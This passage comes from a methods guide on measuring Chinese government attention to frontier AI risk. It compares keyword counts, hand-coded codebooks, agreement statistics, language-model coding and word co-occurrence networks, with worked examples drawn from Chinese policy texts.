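An unexpected omission is worth investigating, but it may have an ordinary explanation. For example, the 2025 Action Plan lacks the "human control" clause, but Premier Li made the point aloud at the same conference. Similarly, Xi's 2026 speech includes "safe, reliable and controllable" without "fairness", but that shorter formula was already in the Politburo summary of April 2025, so Xi had switched formulas, which is less significant than dropping a commitment.

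A better method is to keep a register of phrases. For each phrase, the analyst records when each institution first and last used it and whether the wording changed. In the total, the analyst counts each phrase only once per institution.

### Silence and unwritten agreements

The absence of a set phrase is informative because readers expect the phrase. Most other omissions are harder to interpret. For example, the November 2025 arms control white paper links AI to dual-use chemicals but not to nuclear, biological or cyber dangers. Concordia AI believes it is the first policy document directly from the central government to explicitly highlight the chemical danger.

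TC260 had named nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons in its framework two months earlier, and other Chinese government bodies have referred to AI-driven biological and nuclear risks, so ignorance can't explain the omissions. The drafters may have been advertising China's chemical safety workshop. They may also have regarded the other dangers as another department's responsibility, or failed to agree on wording. Reading the zero counts as a lack of concern would probably underestimate the state's attention, but the size of the error can't be determined from the text alone.

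Some invented numbers show how weak such a silence is. Suppose a government worried about AI-aided biological weapons would mention them in this kind of paper 40 percent of the time, and an unworried government 10 percent of the time. An analyst who thinks the two equally likely then finds no mention. The probability that the government is worried becomes:

> (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

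If a text doesn't mention a risk, the estimated probability that its drafters were concerned about it might fall from 50 percent to only 40, whereas a mention would have raised it to 80. The practical rule is to decide before reading which risks a text of that kind should cover. If there was no reason to expect a mention, "not covered" is a better entry than zero.

Keyword counts can also mislead about individual institutions. CAICT's November 2025 report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so a count of that report alone would give CAICT a zero on the subject. Concordia AI found the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

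Talks between governments are harder still, because what leaders agree may never reach an official text. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, an opinion column, compared the accounts:

| Account | What it contained on AI |
|---|---|
| China's official readout | One line on closer coordination, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control" |
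| Trump, to reporters | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, with no details |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Agreement that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" |

The Chinese line mentions neither guardrails nor military action, so a keyword count would find the familiar formula about human control but no explicit risk word. If Bessent's account is right, the count would miss the most specific point of the meeting. But we can't tell from the text whether he overstated that point, in which case the Chinese line would be the better record.

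A search for "human control" would count a 2024 use of the phrase and a much broader 2026 use as equal. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a consensus on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which Sun Chenghao of CISS, in *中美如何做大人工智能合作的蛋糕*, describes as an important red line for military AI. The Chinese readout of 2026 applies the phrase to AI as a whole.

Counts of official texts tend to understate what governments discuss in private. A separate log of meetings can help capture these discussions, with a column for each side's written account and another for spoken remarks. The log should list a point as agreed only if it appears in both sides' accounts, and the keyword count should exclude spoken claims.

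### Mention and priority

CAICT's November 2025 report mentions some frontier risks without giving them high priority. Its frontier risk category includes models resisting alignment and becoming self-aware, so a search for explicit risk words would probably score the report well. But CAICT gave medium-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. It reserved the top grade for severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems.

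CAICT's testing followed the same order. With the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models and rated two of them high-risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Those tests are better evidence of what worried CAICT in 2025 than how often it wrote about AGI.

The "medium-low" grade is also easy to misread, because it reflects low near-term likelihood and immature technology rather than mild harm. CAICT could raise the grade as models improve without changing its view of how severe the harm would be.

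Guidelines on AI emergency response from a leading Chinese standards body mention frontier risks only in passing, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* #23. A count of documents containing a term could give these guidelines the same weight as a report devoted to frontier risks.

Keyword counts overstate a risk's priority whenever writers acknowledge the risk and then turn to something else. An analyst can correct for this by recording, for each hit, whether the passage ranks the risk, gives someone a task, sets a deadline or does none of these.

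### New words for old dangers

A term list reflects the vocabulary of the year it was written. When CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, the topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI. By January 2026, its reports often used *zhinengti* (智能体), the word for AI agents. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), on the AI industry, describes agents as an important form of application that moves models from perception towards making and carrying out decisions by themselves.

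Passages about agents' permissions or access to tools may describe dangers from autonomous systems without mentioning catastrophe or extinction. One Chinese white paper on agents, quoted by CISS, describes an agent that leaves its set course because of a badly matched objective or a failure to manage resources. The paper uses *shikong* ("loss of control") in the compound "behavioural loss of control", but other writers may describe the same fault as overstepping permissions.

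A fixed keyword list will make attention seem to fall as the old terms go out of use. Adding *zhinengti* ("agent") by itself would overstate attention, because most talk of agents is about products. The term is ambiguous even next to *anquan* ("safety" or "security"). CAICT's 2026 evaluations include "intelligent agent safety/security automation tests" in a category for what AI can do for security, so the agents there seem to be tools for defence.

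The analyst should update the keyword list each year, based on reading new texts without searching them first. The analyst should then run the new list over the earlier years and publish the old and new series side by side. Otherwise, a jump in 2026 may only reflect keywords added that year.

### Official prose that AI may have drafted

Officials may also have begun to write with AI, which could change how often common words appear even if policy stays the same. Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for signs of this in 3,068 documents from ten sources, six Chinese and four American. They compared documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, with others from 2024 to April 2026.

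The scores below come from Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into sections, classifies each as AI-written or not, and returns the fraction that is AI-written. Each score is an average of that fraction for the Chinese sources. The 95% intervals come from repeatedly resampling the documents.

| Chinese source | 2021 | 2025 | 2026, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC website | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
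| Ministry of Science and Technology briefings | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| *PLA Daily* commentary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| State Council documents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Other ministries' documents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.01) |
| Official policy commentary | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |

A score of 0.13 means that Pangram flagged 13 percent of the average document, not that AI wrote 13 percent of the documents. The commentary on services for foreign visitors, which uses *anquan* 11 times in one point, scored 1.00, the maximum. If AI tools tend to produce such stock phrases, wider use of the tools could raise the count of *anquan*. But officials wrote a lot of similar prose before chatbots existed, and one example can't show that AI tools have this tendency.

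The low scores for 2021 are some evidence that Pangram doesn't simply mistake bureaucratic Chinese for machine writing, but independent testing of its accuracy in Chinese is limited, and its maker helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The larger gap is that they measured signs of AI writing but did not compare how often flagged and unflagged passages mention risk. They also had no separate source for the foreign ministry's texts, which matter most for international corpora. The State Council's documents, the most authoritative in the sample, scored close to zero. Some flagged texts may also come from outside experts. One text in the official policy commentary that scored 1.00 carries the name of a Tsinghua professor.

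A rough calculation limits the possible effect. Suppose AI wrote 13 percent of the CAC's text and used *anquan* twice as often as human writers. The overall rate would then be:

> 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 = 1.13

That is a rise of 13 percent, which could matter in a large corpus where the real trend is small but couldn't explain a doubling. AI tools could also lower the count if they avoid the word, so the direction of any bias is unknown for now. Anyone with a large corpus could test for it by comparing word rates in flagged and unflagged texts from the same source and year.

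### What counting is good for

One person can search hundreds of documents for keywords in an afternoon, and a critic can repeat the search and find mistakes. A reader's judgement that a text "sounds worried" is much harder to check. A program also applies the same rule to every text, while a person who expects alarm to rise may start to see it everywhere.

Keyword counting works best for explicit terms that are rare. An analyst can read every use of "extinction" or "existential risk" in an hour. *Anquan* appears so often, and in so many senses, that its total means little unless someone also reads a large sample of the passages. Counts of common words are more useful for finding passages than as results.

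### Checking a term list by reading

The first check is whether the corpus contains the right texts. When Atkinson and O'Bryan checked a sample of 200 documents, they found pages that contained little more than a link. They then searched the whole corpus and found 29 such pages, including four on which the science ministry announced ethics guidelines. In a count of risk words, each page would have looked like an official document that didn't mention risk. They recovered the full text of 28. A corpus can also include irrelevant texts. Atkinson and O'Bryan collected a set of commentary by searching for AI terms, but one of their randomly chosen examples from it is an article on China's carbon market that never mentions AI.

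The next step is to read a sample of passages that the search found and a sample of those it didn't, and to decide for each whether it is about the risk. It is best to do this without seeing which passages were hits. Two figures summarise the result:

> precision = relevant hits / all hits  
> recall = relevant hits / all relevant passages

Low precision means many false positives, and low recall means many false negatives.

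Take an invented corpus of 1,000 passages in which *shikong* appears in 40. The analyst reads all 40 and a random 120 of the other 960:

| Passages read | About loss of control of AI | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hits | 24 | 16 |
| 120 non-hits | 3 | 117 |

Of the 40 passages the search found, 24 were relevant, so precision is 60 percent. Three of the 120 sampled non-hits were also relevant, which suggests about 24 among all 960. The estimated true number of relevant passages is therefore 48, compared with the search's count of 40, and recall is about 50 percent.

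The recall estimate is imprecise because it depends on only three passages. The Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to between 5 and 70 missed passages, so recall could be anywhere from about 25 to 83 percent. Reading more non-hits would narrow the range, especially non-hits that contain related words such as 不可控 or "human control", where missed passages are most likely. The analyst should sample that group separately and scale up its count of missed passages by the size of the group.

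The share of relevant hits can change from year to year, so each year's hits need a separate check. Suppose *shikong* appears in 40 passages one year, 24 of them about loss of control of AI. The next year it appears in 50, but only 20 are about loss of control of AI because more of them concern weapons knowledge. Total hits would have risen by a quarter, while relevant hits would have fallen by a sixth.

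## Coding passages by hand

A keyword search matches *shikong* ("loss of control") whatever it refers to, but a reader can usually tell its meaning from the passage. In coding, people read each passage and assign it to defined categories, and the analyst counts the passages in each category instead of counting words. This removes many false positives and catches passages with unexpected vocabulary, but the result depends on the coders' judgement, so researchers write their rules down in a codebook.

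### How a codebook works

A codebook lists and defines the categories, specifies the unit that coders label (such as a document, paragraph or sentence) and gives rules for doubtful cases.

The unit of coding affects how much attention TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) appears to give to frontier risk. Its English text lists 26 risks, from biased output to broken supply chains. One is that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and the last is that AI could copy itself and compete with people for control. If the unit is the document, the framework counts as covering both dangers, the same as a report devoted entirely to them. Each danger is only one item in 26, or about 4 percent, if the unit is the listed risk.

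Definitions matter as much as the unit. The English phrase "loss of control" appears in a TC260 item about finance, energy and traffic, alongside interruptions and degraded performance. TC260 attributes these faults to improper use or outside attack. Its item on AI that seizes control does not contain the phrase. A coder who defines loss of control as any malfunction will include both items, while one who requires a system that people can no longer stop will probably include only the item on seizing control.

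Many passages mix subjects, so a study of frontier risk should let coders give one passage several labels. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) allows only one. It classifies paragraphs of Chinese central government policy by the kind of instruction they give officials. When a paragraph contained mixed signals, the coders labelled each sentence and gave the paragraph whichever label covered the largest part. That works for a study of how Beijing instructs its officials, but it would miss risks that the texts seldom mention. A paragraph with four sentences on economic growth and one on loss of control would count only as economic.

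Sun and colleagues also told coders not to label by keywords alone and to use "unsure" only as a last resort. Both rules would transfer well to Chinese texts on AI risk, where the same word often has several meanings.

Coders can also record specificity and priority. TC260's first framework has one item on weapons and one on AI that seizes control. To reduce the weapons risk, TC260 asks for training data without sensitive weapons material and better tracing of how people use AI systems. It puts the risk of AI seizing control under ethics, where the technical measures are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for key sectors. TC260 doesn't mention self-copying or attempts to seize control in those measures. A coder who recorded countermeasures would therefore rate the weapons risk as a higher priority.

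### AGORA's ready-made tags

Researchers can start from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of AI laws, standards and similar documents from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It held over 330 documents at its launch (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, 2024) and is still growing, with a release in June 2026 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AGORA Dataset*, 2026). According to CSET, its tags cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application.

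AGORA's entry for TC260's first framework has 10 tags for risks and 18 for governance strategies. According to a notice on the entry, a second editor has yet to review the tags and the summary, so anyone who uses them as data is relying on a first reading.

The tags apply to the whole document, a larger problem that review wouldn't solve. They can show that a risk is present but not whether TC260 gave it a clause or a chapter. AGORA's copy also omits the framework's table matching risks to countermeasures, so anyone coding how much priority each risk gets should work from the official version.

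The same limits affect larger projects built on the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to check about 1,000 AGORA documents for different kinds of risk. It found that security vulnerabilities were among the most widely covered risks, and dangers from interacting AI systems were among the least covered. But most of the documents are American and in English, as the project warns, so the ranking is weak evidence about China.

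### A comparison of Chinese and American documents

The most detailed hand coding of Chinese texts on AI risk comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The team finished its analysis that June.

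The researchers adapted AGORA's categories to label passages rather than whole documents, and added a category for dangerous capabilities. They went through each document line by line and extracted 430 quotes, each of which could receive several labels.

| Issuer | Chinese documents | Chinese quotes | US documents | US quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 115 | 3 | 22 |
| Communist Party | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
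| Government agencies and executive | 11 | 57 | 9 | 161 |
| Legislature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 241 | 14 | 189 |

Companies supplied 48 percent of the Chinese quotes but 12 percent of the American ones, and 85 percent of the American quotes came from the executive branch. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between companies and governments.

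For each risk, two authors independently graded how far the two countries' documents overlapped, then settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
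| Strong | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The dangerous capabilities category is the closest to frontier risk. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattack, mass persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap between Chinese and American documents on weapons, although the American documents mentioned them more often. TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety requirements for generative AI, but removed the mention in a later draft.

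CAICT included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety tests. It filed them under content security as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category after "bottom lines" and "red lines". By contrast, President Biden asked in his 2023 executive order on AI how much AI would add to what a would-be weapons maker could already find on the internet. A keyword count would treat the two mentions alike, but the coders could see that CAICT was worried about forbidden content and the White House about new abilities.

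Evidence on the other capabilities was more uneven. TC260 noted that AI could write malware. The Chinese documents showed little recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability, though regulators had long worried about algorithms that can sway public opinion. Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, which American documents discussed far more. The single grade of "moderate" hides these differences, so a study of loss of control would need a separate category for it.

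The grades also measure similarity rather than attention. Two countries that each mentioned a danger once, in the same way, could receive "strong", while two that were both very concerned about different aspects of a problem could receive "weak".

These findings are now historical. The American side relied heavily on Biden's order, which was rescinded before the paper came out. On the Chinese side, TC260 published its first framework three months after the coding ended. The framework's weapons item is about lowering the skills non-experts need, which is close to the concern the coders had found mainly in American documents. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, lists the framework's latest edition under 14 September 2026.

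Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each government presents its priorities to its own public. Their rules therefore excluded the Global AI Governance Initiative, which was six months old when they collected their documents. As a result, the study can't measure attention to frontier risk in China's international texts at any date, or show whether Chinese diplomats spoke about it more or less than domestic regulators did.

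### How far coders agree

Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. They regarded qualitative coding as inherently interpretive and relied instead on expertise and shared review. Coders flagged uncertain cases for the team, and an editor checked samples from the whole corpus. This is a reasonable way to find topics for talks, where a misplaced quote does little harm, but measuring change is more demanding because readers need to know whether a second team would find the same trend.

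The obvious statistic, the percentage of passages on which coders agree, can be very misleading when a risk is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each is about loss of control:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 5 | 5 |
| **Coder A: no** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 percent of the passages. But each says "no" 90 percent of the time, so they would often agree by luck. If they labelled passages at random at those rates, both would say "yes" to 1 percent and "no" to 81 percent, and they would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

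> κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)  
> κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders had instead agreed on 45 "yes" and 45 "no" passages, they would still have agreed on 90 percent of passages, but kappa would have been 0.80.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement. Each coder marked 10 passages as relevant, but they agreed on only 5 of the 15 that either of them marked. An analyst could report 5 passages by counting only those both coders marked, or 15 by counting those either marked. Switching from the first rule to the second between two years could triple the count without any change in the texts.

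Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares people and models on text classifications from 13 political science articles, defines it this way:

> α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the mix of labels)

For the invented coders, alpha is about 0.45, which is too low to support even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's thresholds. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) gives those thresholds as 0.667 to 0.800 for tentative conclusions and above 0.800 for reliability.

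But kappa is unstable when one label is rare. If each invented coder changed just one "no" to match the other's "yes", kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.59. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 for the original invented table is 0.88, twice the kappa. It is safest to publish the table itself, so that readers can see how few passages both coders marked "yes".

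The study by Chang and colleagues also shows how strongly a codebook can affect the result. They coded 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy paragraphs by whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned a different policy. The first labels treated a pair as unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different. The final codebook was stricter, requiring both paragraphs to concern the same programme, regime or initiative for a pair to count as related.

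Two experts then applied the stricter rule to 119 of the pairs. They agreed with each other 88 percent of the time on whether a pair was related, but each matched the original labels only about 43 to 45 percent of the time. A tracker that tightened its definition of loss of control in the same way between two editions could report a steep fall in attention that came entirely from the new rule, unless it also recoded the earlier texts.

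### Collecting statements without a count

Wasil and Durgin (2024) took a looser approach in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiling public statements by officials and leading experts about the most extreme dangers of AI. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"), then added terms such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment") based on what they found.

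The compilation includes a statement by computer scientists at Peking University that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves beyond human ability, would be catastrophic by default. It also includes a text in which TC260 told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These quotes show that some Chinese experts and at least one standards body were paying attention to such dangers in 2024.

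The quotes Wasil and Durgin collected can't show how common it was to acknowledge extreme AI risks. They looked for statements that did so, did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are, and said their method was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Ten alarming quotes could come from 20 documents or 20,000, so without a record of the texts they searched and rejected, we can't calculate what share expressed these views.

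Of the seven Chinese examples under safety and security, four come from scientists and three from TC260. Two of the TC260 passages concern illegal or politically forbidden content, so only one official passage is about the dangerous abilities of advanced AI. A collection like this is more useful for building a codebook than for measuring a trend, because it shows coders the range of wording they may meet.

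### Explicit rules for loss of control and weapons

The more recent *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers rules that analysts could adapt to Chinese texts. It examines how places without a frontier AI developer govern general-purpose AI, so its sample excludes China, which has such developers.

They tested each document with an eight-step decision flow that gave special treatment to two risks:

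- **Loss of control:** people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down a system, or it resists oversight or recursively improves itself.
- **Weapons uplift:** advanced AI significantly increases someone's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Coders looked for these two risks before asking whether a provision was specific to general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues chose this order because the second question tended to exclude relevant provisions written about AI as a whole. The same order would suit China's international texts, which often use the general term "AI" even when a passage concerns only very advanced systems.

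Applied to passages from Chinese texts, the definitions give these results:

| Passage | Loss of control | Weapons uplift |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, 2024: AI copies itself and tries to seize control | Yes | No |
| TC260, 2024: attacks or misuse cause loss of control in traffic or energy systems | Doubtful | No |
| TC260, 2024: AI helps non-experts make weapons | No | Yes |
| TC260, 2025: "loss of control" over weapons knowledge | No | Yes |
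| Zhang Jun, 2023: people must be able to press the stop button | Yes | No |
| Xi, 2026: measures to forestall loss of control | Doubtful | No |

The rules put the 2025 weapons passage in the right category and include Zhang's stop button. They don't settle how to code Xi's clause, which names loss of control but describes no scenario. A codebook could give such passages a separate label, so that analysts can report totals with and without them.

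One of Schwab and colleagues' rules would need changing. Their test for documents that don't define general-purpose AI counts provisions that act on a risk, but not those that only cite it as background. That makes sense for laws, but diplomatic texts rarely impose duties, so the rule would exclude many of their statements about risk. The distinction would work better as a code for priority, separating calls for specific measures from general warnings.

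Schwab and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of blank entry. They record a confirmed absence only after a completed search finds nothing, and mark the entry "coverage uncertain" if they can't finish the search. The second label would usually be more accurate for Chinese speeches that are public only in summary.

### Coding by language model

Hand coding is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models apply the codebook. *Introducing the China Policy Document Navigator* describes a database from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which already uses a model to filter and tag tens of thousands of Chinese policy documents on science and technology. Topic tags can help an analyst find documents, but measuring attention to risk requires finer judgements.

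Two studies from 2026 report how well models agree with people on such judgements in Chinese policy texts. Sun and colleagues had three experts practise on weekly batches of about 500 paragraphs and discuss their differences. As they did, their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.67 to 0.86. Sun and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the experts' labels to code a corpus of 3.3 million paragraphs. Chang and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-14B for their harder task of comparing pairs.

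| Kappa | Sun and colleagues: type of instruction | Chang and colleagues: change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Best model given only instructions | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Model trained on expert labels | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The model scores for Sun and colleagues are for the first step of their coding, which sorts passages into positive instructions, prohibitions and neither. In both studies, training on expert labels brought the model's score close to the experts' own agreement. But the close match in Chang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's 0.52 measures agreement with the original labels, most of which followed the lenient rule, while the experts' 0.53 measures agreement between two people applying the stricter rule.

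The models given only instructions are also no longer current. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and all four scored below 0.29 on the main test. Newer models may do much better, so anyone starting a project now should test them on the project's own codebook.

Neither study coded attention to AI risk. Chang and colleagues applied their trained model to China's AI policy from 1980 to 2024 and found 1,147 cases of broadening and 86 of narrowing in the Xi era. But they count extra funding as well as stricter obligations as "broadening", so the figures can't show whether concern about frontier risk grew.

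The closest test of risk coding used English-language news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise the harms in articles from six countries, not including China, and sort the summaries into seven kinds of risk. On 300 summaries the researchers had coded by hand, the model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Its lowest score, 0.76, was for a category that includes loss of human agency. Chinese official prose could be harder to code because of its set phrases and double meanings.

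Even a very accurate model can produce a poor count when few passages discuss the risk. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are about loss of control. A model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, which adds 198 false positives. It labels about 98 percent of all passages correctly, but only 90 of the 288 passages it flags, or 31 percent, are about loss of control.

Rare cases also make the model hard to test. In the first 300 pairs that Chang and colleagues coded, only six narrowed an earlier policy and none reversed one, so they searched for likely examples to add. If 1 percent of passages concern loss of control, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, too few to estimate how many the model misses. An analyst can add passages about shutdown, self-copying and human control to the test set, but must then weight the results to reflect how common such passages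 are in the full corpus. For a few dozen international texts, it is simpler to have two people read everything and use the model to look for passages they missed.

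## Mapping which words occur together

Coders decide what "safety" means in a passage by reading it. Researchers can also infer its meaning across a whole corpus from the words nearby, without choosing categories first. If *anquan* usually appears near "data" and "leak", the writers probably have information security in mind. If it appears near "shutdown" and "human control", their concern is closer to frontier risk. Researchers often draw the result as a semantic network, in which each word is a node and a link joins two words that occur together more often than by chance.

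A related technique, topic modelling, groups words into themes according to which documents they appear in together. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that researchers who used it to compare Chinese, EU and US policies on AI found significant differences in priorities. But two texts can cover the same themes and still use "safety" in different senses. Semantic networks are better suited to detecting this because they link words that occur together in much shorter stretches of text.

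In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) built such networks from official EU, US and Chinese texts of 2023 to 2025. They wanted to know why the three governments use similar words about AI but regulate it so differently.

### How the networks work

Guo and Zhang first split the Chinese texts into words (tokens) with jieba, a standard program, and a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. The dictionary keeps compounds such as 生成合成 ("generation and synthesis") as single tokens. Its entries can change the result. For example, if it lists 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") as one token, the link between *anquan* ("safe") and *kekong* ("controllable") disappears.

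They then moved a window of 15 tokens through each text, a length meant to match a complex policy clause. Two words co-occur if they are in the same window. Raw counts of co-occurrence favour common words, since "AI" is near almost everything in these documents. Guo and Zhang therefore used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

> NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

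Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. The fraction in the brackets divides how often the words occur together by how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means they occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always occur together.

Without the division by −ln *p*(*x*, *y*), pairs of rare words get disproportionately high scores, as *Two Roads Diverged* (2016) explains in its network study of how Twitter users wrote about *guanxi* (the Chinese idea of personal connections). The division lowers those scores, but a word that occurs only once or twice still provides little evidence.

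Guo and Zhang removed links with negative scores, except that a few protected words, including "AI" and "safety", kept a link if the raw number of co-occurrences was high enough. They then calculated two main measures for each node. Degree centrality is the share of all possible links that the node has. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how well connected the node's neighbours are.

### Three meanings of safety

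| Texts | Most connected node | Words closest to "safety" or *anquan*, with NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | "High risk" (0.367) | Health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| US | "Risk" (0.388) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | *Anquan* (0.286) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights/interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China use a shared vocabulary to govern different things. In their reading, the EU certifies AI as a product that must not harm people's health or rights, the US tries to make it a reliable system, and China manages it as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that governments can agree on the word "safety" without agreeing on what they are regulating.

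If this idea is right, comparing how often Chinese and American texts mention safety would be close to meaningless. It is plausible because *anquan* can refer to many things, but the networks are weaker evidence for it than they look.

One problem is the prominence of *anquan*. Its score of 0.286 means that it has 14 of 49 possible links, the same as "safety" in the EU and US networks. *Anquan* comes first in China only because the other Chinese words have fewer links, and some of its own links may have been kept because it was a protected word.

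Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a bridge, the only node that directly connects technical words such as "model" with political ones such as "society". Network analysts usually measure bridging by betweenness, the share of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node. *Anquan* has a betweenness of 0.051, compared with 0.298 for "research and development" (研发).

### How many uses are behind the scores

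Guo and Zhang report how many windows contain each word, which makes it possible to estimate how often the words occur. "Stability" (稳定) is in 135 windows and *anquan* in 2,294, and the two share 128. If *N* is the total number of windows, the formula becomes:

> 0.2424 = ln[128*N* / (2294 × 135)] / ln(*N* / 128)

This gives a total of about 6,200 windows, and the figures for "rights/interests" (权益) give the same total. *Anquan* is therefore in about 37 percent of all windows, so many words will appear near it by chance.

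The number of uses depends on how far the window moves at each step. If it moves one token at a time, each use of a word appears in up to 15 successive windows. Guo and Zhang don't give the step size, but their other figures support a step of one token. "Employment" occurs 16 times in the US texts and appears in 240 windows, which is exactly 15 for each use. "Society" (社会) occurs 43 times in the Chinese texts and appears in 562 windows. With a step of two tokens, 43 uses could appear in at most 344 windows.

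On that assumption, 135 windows correspond to about nine uses of "stability". There could be a few more if some uses were close together, because their windows would overlap.

| Chinese word | Windows | Shared with *anquan* | Approximate uses | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (稳定) | 135 | 128 | 9 | 0.242 |
| Evaluation (测评) | 105 | 99 | 7 | 0.226 |
| Rights/interests (权益) | 75 | 75 | 5 | 0.225 |
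| Threateningness (威胁性) | 60 | 60 | 4 | 0.214 |
| Society (社会) | 562 | 357 | 43 | 0.189 |
| Severity (严重) | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0.186 |

Even so, the link between stability and *anquan* is probably not due to chance. If each of nine uses independently had a 37 percent chance of being near *anquan*, all nine would be near it only about once in 7,700 tries. With only two uses, both would be near it 14 percent of the time. Five of the 20 closest words in the Chinese list have about two uses each, so they are weak evidence of a link.

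The order of the list is also fragile. No word can appear with *anquan* more than 2.7 times as often as chance, because *anquan* is already in 37 percent of the windows. "Rights/interests" and "severity" both reach that limit because *anquan* is in every window where they occur. "Rights/interests" scores higher only because it occurs about five times, while "severity" occurs about twice. "Stability" ranks first because it is more frequent, even though it appears with *anquan* slightly less consistently than either of them.

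It is harder to tell what "stability" means in those nine uses, because 稳定 can describe a technical service as well as a society. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services use it once in each sense. Article 4 bans content that undermines social stability, and Article 13 requires providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service. Guo and Zhang take the word's first place as confirmation that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order", but the Article 13 sense is close to the reliability they consider typical of the US.

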